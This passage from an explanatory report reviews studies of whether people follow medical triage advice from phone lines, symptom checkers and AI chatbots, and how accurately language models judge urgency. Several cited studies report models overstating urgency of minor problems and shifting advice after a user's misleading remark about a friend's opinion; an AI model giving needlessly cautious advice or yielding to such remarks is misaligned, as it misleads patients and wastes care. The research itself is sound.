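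In a postal survey that Nakubulwa and colleagues cite, more than 80% of NHS 111 users said they had followed the advice they were given. In the London records, the figure was 49% across all types of advice. People who follow advice may be more likely to return a survey, and the records miss some care, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

### What symptom checker users say they will do

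Buoy is an American chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends a level of care. In *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans*, Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019) compared users' plans for seeking care before and after 158,083 sessions in 2018. The share who were unsure what to do fell from 34% to 21%. Among those who had a plan both times, 65% kept the same level of care, 32% chose something less urgent and 4% chose something more urgent.

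After using Buoy, about nine people moved to less urgent plans for each one who moved to more urgent plans, but part of this drop in urgency may come from the answer options. Users could choose "watch and wait" or self-treatment only in the second question, so those who had planned to stay at home from the start couldn't say so until then. The analysis covered only 12% of sessions, because most users didn't give their plans. Winn and colleagues don't report whether the new plans matched Buoy's advice, or what users did afterwards.

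In *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, Miller, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) gave the Ada symptom checker to 523 patients in a London GP's waiting room. Of the 494 who said whether it had changed their decision, 86% said no, 12.8% would have chosen something less urgent, such as a pharmacist or a later appointment, and six people (1.2%) would have gone to A&E. These patients were already waiting to see a doctor, so they had little reason to change their minds. Some of the researchers worked for Ada, and Ada staff recruited the patients.

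Studies that ask people later what they did tend to be very small. Miller and colleagues mention an American survey about another symptom checker, Isabel, in which 14 of the 26 people told to go to an emergency department said they went. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) describes a Dutch study that asked 192 users of an online triage system whether they intended to follow its advice. Only 35 answered a later survey about what they had done, and 20 of them (57%) had followed the advice. Adherence among all 192 could have been anywhere from 10% to 92%, depending on how many of the other 157 followed it.

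The NHS tested four online triage systems in different parts of England in 2017 and asked users in Suffolk and London what they planned to do. A review by Chambers and colleagues reports that users generally meant to follow the advice, except when it was to call 999 or go to an emergency department. People who got that advice tended to prefer seeing a GP or, in Suffolk, looking after themselves. The review gives no figures for this.

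NHS 111 later launched an online version. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* (Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven, 2023) cites a questionnaire study that found adherence of 67.5% among online users, compared with 88% among telephone callers. The 88% is much higher than any rate in the linked records, but the difference between the two groups may still be real. People may find it easier to dismiss a web page than a person on the phone, or those who choose the website may be less worried to begin with.

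*Examining GP online consultation in a primary care setting* (Nijhof, Ingram and colleagues, 2021) used patients' records to check whether people in England followed the advice they got online. It covered 189 people who had consulted their GP practice online, mostly about minor problems such as coughs and sore throats. Of the 40 told to seek urgent or emergency care, 16 did. Of the 67 told to see a GP without urgency, 43 did, and of the eight told to see a GP urgently, seven did. The GP results are based on few patients, but they are encouraging for someone like the 56-year-old with rectal bleeding, who needs a GP rather than an ambulance.

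### A questionnaire and a chatbot with the same medical logic

Few users of the free symptom checker Symptomate plan to go to an emergency department when advised to. *A multinational survey of patient utilization* (Gellert, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2023) covered 2,113 of its users in early 2021, about 1% of the total. Of those advised to go, 12% said they would. Another 54.6% planned to see a doctor elsewhere, 24.2% planned to look after themselves and about 9% were unsure.

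Symptomate may still have sent more people to hospital. Before using it, only 1.8% of those surveyed planned to get emergency care. It recommended emergency care to 33.8%, and nearly nine in ten people who got its most urgent advice didn't intend to follow it. Even so, across all users, the share planning to go to an emergency department tripled to about 5.4%. Some of the extra people had been undecided and might have gone anyway.

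Infermedica, the company behind Symptomate, has since added a chatbot version. A language model holds the conversation, but the same program as before chooses the questions and decides how urgent the case is. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,533 completed questionnaires with 16,357 completed chats from January to August 2025. The table shows how many of those who answered a survey at the end intended to follow the advice.

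| Advice | Questionnaire | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look after yourself | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| See a doctor | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| Go to an emergency room | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

Chatbot users were more than twice as likely to say they would follow emergency advice, and much more likely to accept advice to stay at home. They were no more likely, and perhaps slightly less likely, to accept advice to make an ordinary doctor's visit. If the conversation itself caused these differences, it would mean that people take the same medical judgement more seriously when they can talk it through, which would be good news for AI assistants.

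But people chose which version to use, and those who like explaining things in their own words may differ in other ways from those who prefer ticking boxes. The researchers adjusted only for age and sex. The survey's response rate was 5.9% among questionnaire users and 31.2% among chatbot users, and that difference alone could produce a gap of this size. For example, a fifth of the people sent to an emergency room might have meant to go, whichever version they used. If questionnaire users who didn't mean to go were twice as likely to answer the survey as those who did, only 11% of the questionnaire users who answered would have said they intended to go.

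Only 54% of people who started a chat finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire, so the chatbot users who reached the survey may have been unusually patient or worried. The two tools may also give different advice despite sharing the same program, because the chatbot's language model first has to turn people's words into symptoms. This step had a precision of 73% in an internal check. All the researchers worked for Infermedica, though they acknowledge most of these problems and don't claim that the chatbot caused the difference.

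Even with the chatbot, about three in four people sent to an emergency room didn't intend to go, and almost nine in ten told to call an ambulance didn't intend to call one. (Randomised tests, which come later, are a better guide to whether talking to an AI changes people's decisions.)

### Asking again to get a different answer

Some people respond to unwelcome advice by answering the questions again. In *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App*, Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues (2025) studied 62,006 adults who used a Brazilian private hospital's app to seek urgent care. Users picked one of 17 complaints, such as headache or abdominal pain, and answered a few questions. The app then either queued them for an online consultation or told them to go to an emergency department.

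Users started another set of questions after 66% of the emergency recommendations, but after only 9% of the recommendations for an online consultation. (The paper describes these as percentages of users, but there were 114,525 emergency recommendations, far more than there were users.) Only about 9% of users went back a screen, for instance to change an answer. More than a quarter went through at least four sets of questions, and one person went through 63.

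The app's records don't show why people tried more than one complaint. The obvious explanation is that they had opened the app to talk to a doctor online and kept trying until it let them, but someone with both a headache and stomach pain could have a good reason to try two. The online doctors sent 13.7% of the cases recommended for a consultation to an emergency department, though the study doesn't say how many of these patients had already received that advice from the app.

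A general-purpose assistant makes it even easier to try again. The 56-year-old could open a new chat, write "a bit of blood when I wipe" without mentioning the three weeks, and might get a more comforting reply. Unlike the Brazilian patients, they would not already be in a queue to see a doctor.

### Why people don't go

Some people who ignore urgent advice are right to do so. Lewis and colleagues found that, among callers in Yorkshire and the Humber who went to an emergency department as told, 15.8% were admitted to hospital and 16.5% didn't need anything that only an emergency department could provide. Callers who went after being told to look after themselves or see a GP were admitted more than twice as often (36.7%). Some of them may have got worse after the call, and a GP may have sent others, but their higher admission rate suggests that people often know something about their condition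 that the phone assessment didn't pick up.

Nobody followed up the people who stayed away, so this doesn't show that they were right to do so. Of every 1,000 people told to go, about 314 didn't. If they were as ill as those who went, about 50 of them needed admission. They were probably less ill on average, so the true number is likely lower, but even half as many would be a serious harm.

Other users never had an emergency. For *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps* (Wetzel, Preiser and colleagues, 2024), 48 German users of Ada kept diaries for six weeks. Some entered conditions they already knew about to see whether the app would recognise them, including one person with fever and a headache after a COVID vaccination. People testing an app this way have no reason to follow its advice, which may partly explain why Symptomate users intend to follow its advice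 much less often than callers actually follow advice from phone lines.

The reason users give most clearly for not following urgent advice is that they don't believe it. One diarist with a sore throat and no fever thought it "exaggerated to go to the emergency room". Pairon and colleagues report that people often reject urgent online advice because they think it inappropriate or unnecessary. In a Dutch study they describe, people's main reasons for not following a triage app's advice included preferring their own judgement and being unable to describe the problem accurately in the app, which is a good reason to doubt its answer.

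Lewis and colleagues found little difference in how many callers went to an emergency department after advice from a nurse or doctor compared with advice from a call handler with no clinical training. Callers were slightly more likely to accept self-care advice from a clinician. The comparison is uncertain because clinicians may have taken the harder calls.

Access affects people's choices too. In the same study, 15.1% of those told to see a GP or similar service within an hour went to an emergency department, compared with 3.4% of those told to do so within 24 hours. The first group was probably more ill, but many who went to an emergency department may have been unable to find a GP that quickly. Travel, work and childcare can also keep people at home who would go to the hospital if it were next door.

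The price of treatment can't explain much in England, where NHS emergency care is free to most people. It could matter a great deal for Symptomate's users, since 41% of the people in its 2021 survey were in the US. Gellert and colleagues put the average cost of treating a routine problem in the US at $530 to $2,032 in an emergency department and $167 in a doctor's office, which would give many people a reason to try the office first. The effect of cost remains a guess, because Gellert and colleagues didn't compare users in different countries and Marecka and colleagues had no data on where people lived.

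Some people don't follow the advice because they misremember it, feel better before they act on it, or want a second opinion. Nakubulwa and colleagues list all three among the common reasons in earlier research. For people who misremember, an assistant has an advantage over a phone call because its advice stays on the screen.

Fear is the explanation with the least direct support, partly because none of these studies measured how frightened people were. Many people who don't go to an emergency department still look for medical help, which people avoiding bad news don't do. Of every 1,000 people in London advised to go to an emergency department, 576 didn't go there first, and about 220 of those went to an out-of-hours GP or a walk-in centre. More than half of the Symptomate users sent to an emergency department in 2021 planned to see another doctor. Fear is a more plausible explanation for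 some of those who used no service, but that group also includes people who got better, saw their own GP or never believed the advice.

One German diarist's experience shows how hard it can be to separate these reasons. Ada advised the diarist to go to the emergency room, and they could not get to see a doctor. They were very worried all day and wanted to go to the emergency room that evening, but by then the symptoms had eased a little, so they waited until the next day.

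## Do AI assistants understate or overstate urgency?

Ignoring an assistant's urgent advice is a mistake only if the advice is right. It is hard to say how often such advice is right, because the best-known error rates depend heavily on how researchers asked the question and which answers they counted as correct.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The cases came from 30 scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with test results and signs such as pulse added. The researchers sent each case 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex and whether the message mentioned an obstacle to care or a remark that could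 mislead, such as a friend's opinion. ChatGPT Health, which ran on gpt-5-mini, had to choose one of four levels of care. Three doctors had already used clinical guidelines to choose the right answers.

Half of the cases had a single right answer. The table shows the results for those.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
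| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 128 times. A peer reviewer objected that the 16 variations barely changed the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times.

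The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some of the DKA replies, it named the condition and warned that it could get worse, but called some of the results reassuring and gave the same advice. These warnings were of little help because the replies also said that care could wait.

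The errors on minor problems were milder. Most were one step too urgent, and ChatGPT Health sent none of these patients to an emergency department. But it overstated the urgency in 95% of responses when it was given only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when it was also given test results. Most people asking about a sore throat don't have a negative strep test to report, so the 95% figure better reflects ordinary use.

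This rate also rests on only four scenarios. In one, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding that the doctors considered safe to monitor at home. ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 responses, according to the paper's supplement. Similar caution would be correct for the 56-year-old who has been bleeding for three weeks.

### The suicide-crisis messages

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested seven scenarios in which someone described suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health could show a banner linking to 988, the US crisis line, but did so in only 41 of 224 responses. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought of a method, but in none of the 16 when his message also included normal blood test results, even though these did not make him any safer.

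Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The evidence that they were inconsistent is much stronger than the evidence that they were inverted. By the supplement's classification, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people who had identified a method and 25 of 128 responses to people who hadn't, but 23 of those 25 came from one scenario. Replies without a banner could still recommend help, and every reply to the man with normal blood tests advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

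### How much depends on the test format

Few people write to a chatbot the way the researchers did. Their prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, pick a letter from A to D, state its confidence and answer without asking questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these rules mattered. In the first version, from March 2026, they attributed the measured triage failures to the format rather than the models' ability. They softened that conclusion after a larger replication gave more complicated results.

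Their first study included an asthma case of their own, which they gave to each of five models 25 times with lettered answer choices and 25 times without. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it four times and Gemini 3 Flash chose it six times. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

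For the replication, the researchers gave only the basic variant of each of the original 60 cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote each case the way a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and had a doctor check the rewrites.

| Message | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
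| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |

On the original prompts, the six models under-triaged the emergency in 8 of 48 responses (17%). This rate can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 52%, which covers all 16 variants of each case. On the basic variants alone, ChatGPT Health got one of four emergencies wrong. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health themselves because it wasn't available in their region.

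Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The original scale has nothing between "go to the ER now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the two language models that scored the answers put same-day care in the slower category. This made the tested models seem more dangerous when they answered in their own words. When they had to answer the same messages with a letter, they mostly chose the emergency department. The advice itself may also have changed, since each format produced a new answer, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of the scale.

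All eight errors on the original prompts came from the asthma case without test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the asthma case an emergency both with and without test results, but the doctor who audited a sample of the newer models' answers thought same-day care was appropriate for someone who could still speak in full sentences.

ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate depends heavily on this disagreement. It would fall from 52% to 28% if an appointment within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable for the version without test results, and to 8% if it were acceptable for both versions. The case for calling the version with test results an emergency is stronger, because the patient had low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and a peak flow (a measure of how fast someone can breathe out) of 62% of their best. One doctor's view of a few answers can't settle the disagreement, but a rate that depends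 this much on one patient is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

### Results from newer models

Older models mainly overstated the urgency of minor problems. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed studies of models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, the models correctly identified 67% of emergencies but only 11% of cases suitable for self-care, compared with 68% and 36% for ordinary people.

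In conversation, more recent models seem to lean the other way. *AcuityBench* (2026), from May, tested 12 models on cases with a clear consensus about urgency, once in a question-and-answer format and once in a conversational one. In conversation, all 12 overstated urgency less often and understated it more often. Here are four of them:

| Model | Too urgent, question format | Too urgent, conversation | Not urgent enough, question format | Not urgent enough, conversation |
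| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

Scoring could explain part of the change, as it did with "be seen today", but the change is still a reason to doubt that multiple-choice results describe what users see.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested the public versions of three assistants in July 2026. They asked 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which described emergencies. Respiratory doctors judged the free-text answers without knowing which model had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

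These rates are much lower than the 52% for ChatGPT Health in January, but the questions and the scale were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress. With 50 emergencies, 8% is only four answers. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. When the researchers asked the same questions about ten days later, ChatGPT-5.5's answers were clinically consistent with its first ones for 94% of questions and Grok 4.1's for 85%, so some users would get different advice on another day.

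The size of an error matters as well as its frequency. *ELICITED* (August 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less likely than several open-weight (downloadable) models to understate urgency by several levels. Both models' reported confidence was also lower when they badly understated urgency. When its confidence is low, an assistant could ask another question or refer the user to a person.

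### Advice that should change as the user says more

A written test case usually contains all the information the assistant needs, but a real user may start with just "I feel dizzy". In the Fraile Navarro replication, 60% of the free-text answers advised more urgent care if something the patient had not yet checked or reported turned out to be true, and 37% asked a question. A single-message test doesn't show what the assistant would have advised once the patient replied.

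CARE-Bench, the August 2026 benchmark by Hua and colleagues, tests this by revealing each case in up to three steps, with the model seeing everything the patient has said so far. In one case, a patient first describes recent abdominal pain and frequent urination. The patient then adds that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they nearly faint whenever they stand up, so the right advice is now urgent care.

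The models answer in their own words. GPT-5.5 then classifies each answer by which of four actions it tells the user to take now: give more information, look after themselves, see a doctor without urgency, or get urgent care. "Call an ambulance if you develop chest pain" doesn't count as urgent advice unless the patient already has chest pain. GPT-5.5 also notes when the advice is ambiguous, but still has to choose one action. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%.

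Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 steps. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19% of the time, and their most common mistake was to send the user to a doctor too early. They recognised 73% of the steps that called for urgent care. On the public half of the test, they got every step right in 22% of cases. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised the rate of asking for information when needed to 34%, recognition of urgent steps to 76%, and the share of cases with every step right to 35%.

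The instruction also led GPT-5.5 to miss fewer urgent cases (10%, down from 16%) but to recommend a doctor too early or unnecessarily more often (57%, up from 43%). Google's Gemini Pro remained much less cautious even with the instruction, missing 37% of urgent cases but recommending a doctor too early or unnecessarily only 15% of the time. Some of the errors may have resulted from a length limit, which may have cut short 14% of the answers given without the instruction.

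Most models overstated urgency more often than they understated it on CARE-Bench, but all 12 models understated it more often in AcuityBench's conversations. A likely reason for the difference is that CARE-Bench includes many incomplete descriptions and counts "see a doctor" as too urgent if the assistant should have asked a question first. Telling someone with a vague symptom to see a doctor may be premature but not harmful.

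Researchers disagree about how well models use later information. In CARE-Bench, models averaged 59% accuracy at the last step of each case and 47% across all steps, though the last steps also had a different mix of right answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The models' triage did not improve with information that came after the patient's main complaint.

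### A friend's opinion and the patient's tone

People often mention what someone else thinks, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that misleading remarks like this affected ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of care were both acceptable. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

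The effect was less dangerous than it sounds. Some remarks exaggerated the problem instead of playing it down, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In cases with one right answer, the remarks had no clear effect.

The remarks seem to have mattered more for another model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the DKA case without test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a remark, but in only one of the eight that included a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. This is a single case, but the remarks may have changed Claude's advice in an emergency.

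The tone of a message can also change the advice. *Sense and Sensitivity*, a September 2026 benchmark by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, compared doctors with five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o first rewrote patients' messages to sound more emotional or more hesitant and anxious. The models and the doctors then decided whether each patient could stay at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

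On the original messages, GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%). When the messages were more emotional, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. Most of the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and they often did so even more when the messages were rewritten.

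A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, and so could change which advice is right, so the researchers looked separately at cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over the changes in tone and some changes to the patient's gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and Qwen's by 13, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. The models reacted to the way people wrote, though newer ones may do so less.

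An assistant may have good reason to suit its wording to the user's mood, but the 56-year-old needs the stool test however they write.

### When the advice is right but hard to use

Hua and colleagues' example of the dizzy user shows how an assistant can leave patients to judge the urgency of their own symptoms. ChatGPT listed 13 conditions for calling 911, including chest pain, confusion and loss of coordination. The first was that the dizziness was "new/severe", which would cover many people who had just started feeling dizzy. Someone who took this literally would call an ambulance, while someone who skimmed might stop at the earlier advice to sip water and eat something light.

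Long lists also cause false alarms. Suppose a dizzy person with nothing seriously wrong has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that any given condition applies to them. If their answers are independent, the chance that they pick at least one of 12 is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If a user had a 5% chance of misjudging each condition in a list, independently of the others, they would have a 14% chance of misjudging at least one of three. The 5% is invented, but every extra condition gives the user another chance to misjudge. A shorter list might leave out the one sign that matters, so asking a question first is often better than giving a long or short list.

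Conditional advice works better when the user can check the condition. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, models told the patient with possible DKA to measure their glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't test. Someone with type 1 diabetes probably has a glucose meter at home.

Assistants may be vaguer with patients than with professionals. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models about mental health treatment. Many gave clinicians something like a specialist's opinion but gave the public simpler, more hedged advice.

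Clearly written advice can still be wrong. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of emergency triage tools, clinicians rated the tools' communication with patients as a strength and the appropriateness of the care they recommended as a weakness. A user who can't judge the medical content may trust a well-written reply more than it deserves.

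## How users turn an assistant's advice into a decision

People who argue over how to word a warning assume that the assistant knows enough to give one and that the user takes it in. If the 56-year-old mentions blood but leaves out the three weeks, the assistant may not suggest a stool test. If it does, the user may miss the suggestion in a long reply, or read it and decide that a chatbot can't know. One objection to all three views is that these failures matter more than whether "cancer" comes in the first sentence or the third.

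### Models that did better without people

The main evidence for this objection comes from an Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of imaginary patients, with problems ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. For each patient, participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the plausible conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

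When the models got the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well on the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

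The gap in the level of care matters more here, because someone with rectal bleeding can get a stool test without having heard of ulcerative colitis, but it is also the smaller gap. Across all the groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time. If everyone had copied what the models recommended when given the whole scenario, that would have risen to only 56%. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the people using it could have been due to chance.

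The models Bean and colleagues tested are also old, since they collected their data between August and October 2024. One of the researchers acknowledges the common objection that AI moves faster than academic publishing in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Newer models would probably do better alone, but it is less clear whether people would do better with them, because 2026 models still seldom ask for missing information in CARE-Bench.

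### What people leave out

StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), a commentary on the trial, describes the issue as "the questions or the answers", and both went wrong. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One user, whose imaginary patient had gallstones, didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

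Two people asked GPT-4o about the same patient, who had bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. GPT-4o told the first person to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues cite this as an example of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but the mention of sudden onset could explain the different advice. The advice to the first person was still dangerous, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. GPT-4o could have asked how the headache started.

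People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. In *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions* (2026), Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. According to Techno-Science's *Patients do not behave the same way with an AI*, the reports that people thought a chatbot would analyse were less useful for judging the case than those meant for a doctor. They were also shorter, averaging 229 characters against 256. That difference is small, but it could hold an important detail such as "It came on very suddenly". Bartsch, writing for the University of Würzburg, reports that the team wants developers to show users examples of good descriptions and to have the AI ask for missing details.

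An assistant's questions only work if people notice them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four small studies at Google with people who had their own health questions. In the first, the assistant asked questions for several turns before giving its answer. All ten participants answered the questions, and eight preferred this assistant to one that answered immediately. In the second, the assistant put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Another took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

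The researchers then built a version that showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, and compared it with an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot in a study of 130 people. In the new version, 88% of first replies included a specific question, compared with 8% for the ordinary chatbot, and people were much more likely to respond with details. Participants rated the new version more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. Sayres and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra details led to better advice.

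A rough calculation suggests how much incomplete descriptions could cost. In Bean and colleagues' conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, down from 95% when they saw the whole scenario. The earlier table of 1,000 people with rectal bleeding, of whom 313 got a test, assumed that the assistant had all the facts. If incomplete descriptions cut that number by the same proportion, only about 226 would get a test:

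313 × 0.69 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 227

(The small difference comes from rounding.) The loss of almost 90 people is about twice the gain of 44 from plainer wording in the earlier example. That loss is probably too high for this case, because "I'm 56 and I've had blood in my stool for three weeks" is easier to get right than a description of gallstones. Even so, an assistant may do more good by asking how long the bleeding has lasted than by improving its sentence about cancer.

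### What people miss or discard

A second loss came after the models had mentioned the right condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In each of these groups, fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included a relevant condition. So in roughly half of the conversations where the model mentioned one, the person left it out of their answer.

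People had trouble telling relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. People's final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, and 39% of those were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

This limits the objection to the three views. Whether a reader notices the key point depends partly on framing. The every-cause reply leaves the 56-year-old to sort through six diagnoses, while the test-first reply gives them one thing to do that makes sense whichever diagnosis is right. Bean and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the replies, so their trial can't show how much a shorter or better ordered reply would have helped.

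Participants in all four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. GPT-4o users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the researchers didn't count the difference as significant. People underestimated the danger even after consulting a model, which somewhat supports the case for plain warnings. But the choice of scenarios may have contributed to these underestimates, because when the right answer is an ambulance, the only possible mistake is to choose something less urgent.

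### Ada and ChatGPT compared

A German trial found errors in the other direction. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, recruited 600 people online in March 2024 and gave each person one of 27 case descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either the symptom checker Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms beforehand, so the trial tested only how people used the advice.

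| Right level of care | Correct before Ada | Correct after Ada | Correct before ChatGPT | Correct after ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| See a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada improved people's decisions, mainly by helping them recognise when they could stay at home. ChatGPT seems to have made decisions no better or worse overall, but they shifted towards seeking care. Judging from the percentages, about 123 people in the ChatGPT group had a self-care case, and the number who recognised it fell from 20 to 10. Of the 299 people in the group, 39 switched to more urgent care and 11 to less urgent care.

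The apparent gain in emergencies was about five more correct answers among 22 people, who can have read only about two of the 27 cases, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the gain were real, ChatGPT would have helped five people recognise an emergency while prompting ten needless visits, which most people would consider worthwhile. The fall in self-care was significant, but that analysis also seems to contain an error, because the published odds ratio lies outside its own confidence interval, so the raw change of ten people is a safer guide.

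This trial can't show whether the shift came from ChatGPT's wording or from the level of care it recommended. Models of that period rarely recommended self-care, as the earlier comparison with ordinary people showed, so participants may just have accepted advice to see a doctor. Interviews with 24 other people, who used Ada or ChatGPT themselves while thinking aloud, suggest that the way the information was presented also played a part. One had been fairly sure a case wasn't urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Another, faced with many possible diagnoses, said "before I go crazy, I would see a doctor as soon as possible". Kopka and colleagues found that people who couldn't make sense of the information tended to choose more urgent care.

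Interviewees liked that Ada shows how many people in 100 with such symptoms have each condition. But numbers can make it easy to dismiss a danger. One person read that a type of ankle fracture accounted for 4 in 100 cases and decided to "go with the most likely" cause instead. Someone who treated the 2 in 100 chance of bowel cancer the same way would conclude they had piles. An assistant that gives the number should also explain why such a small risk still justifies a test.

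### Whether people believe the advice

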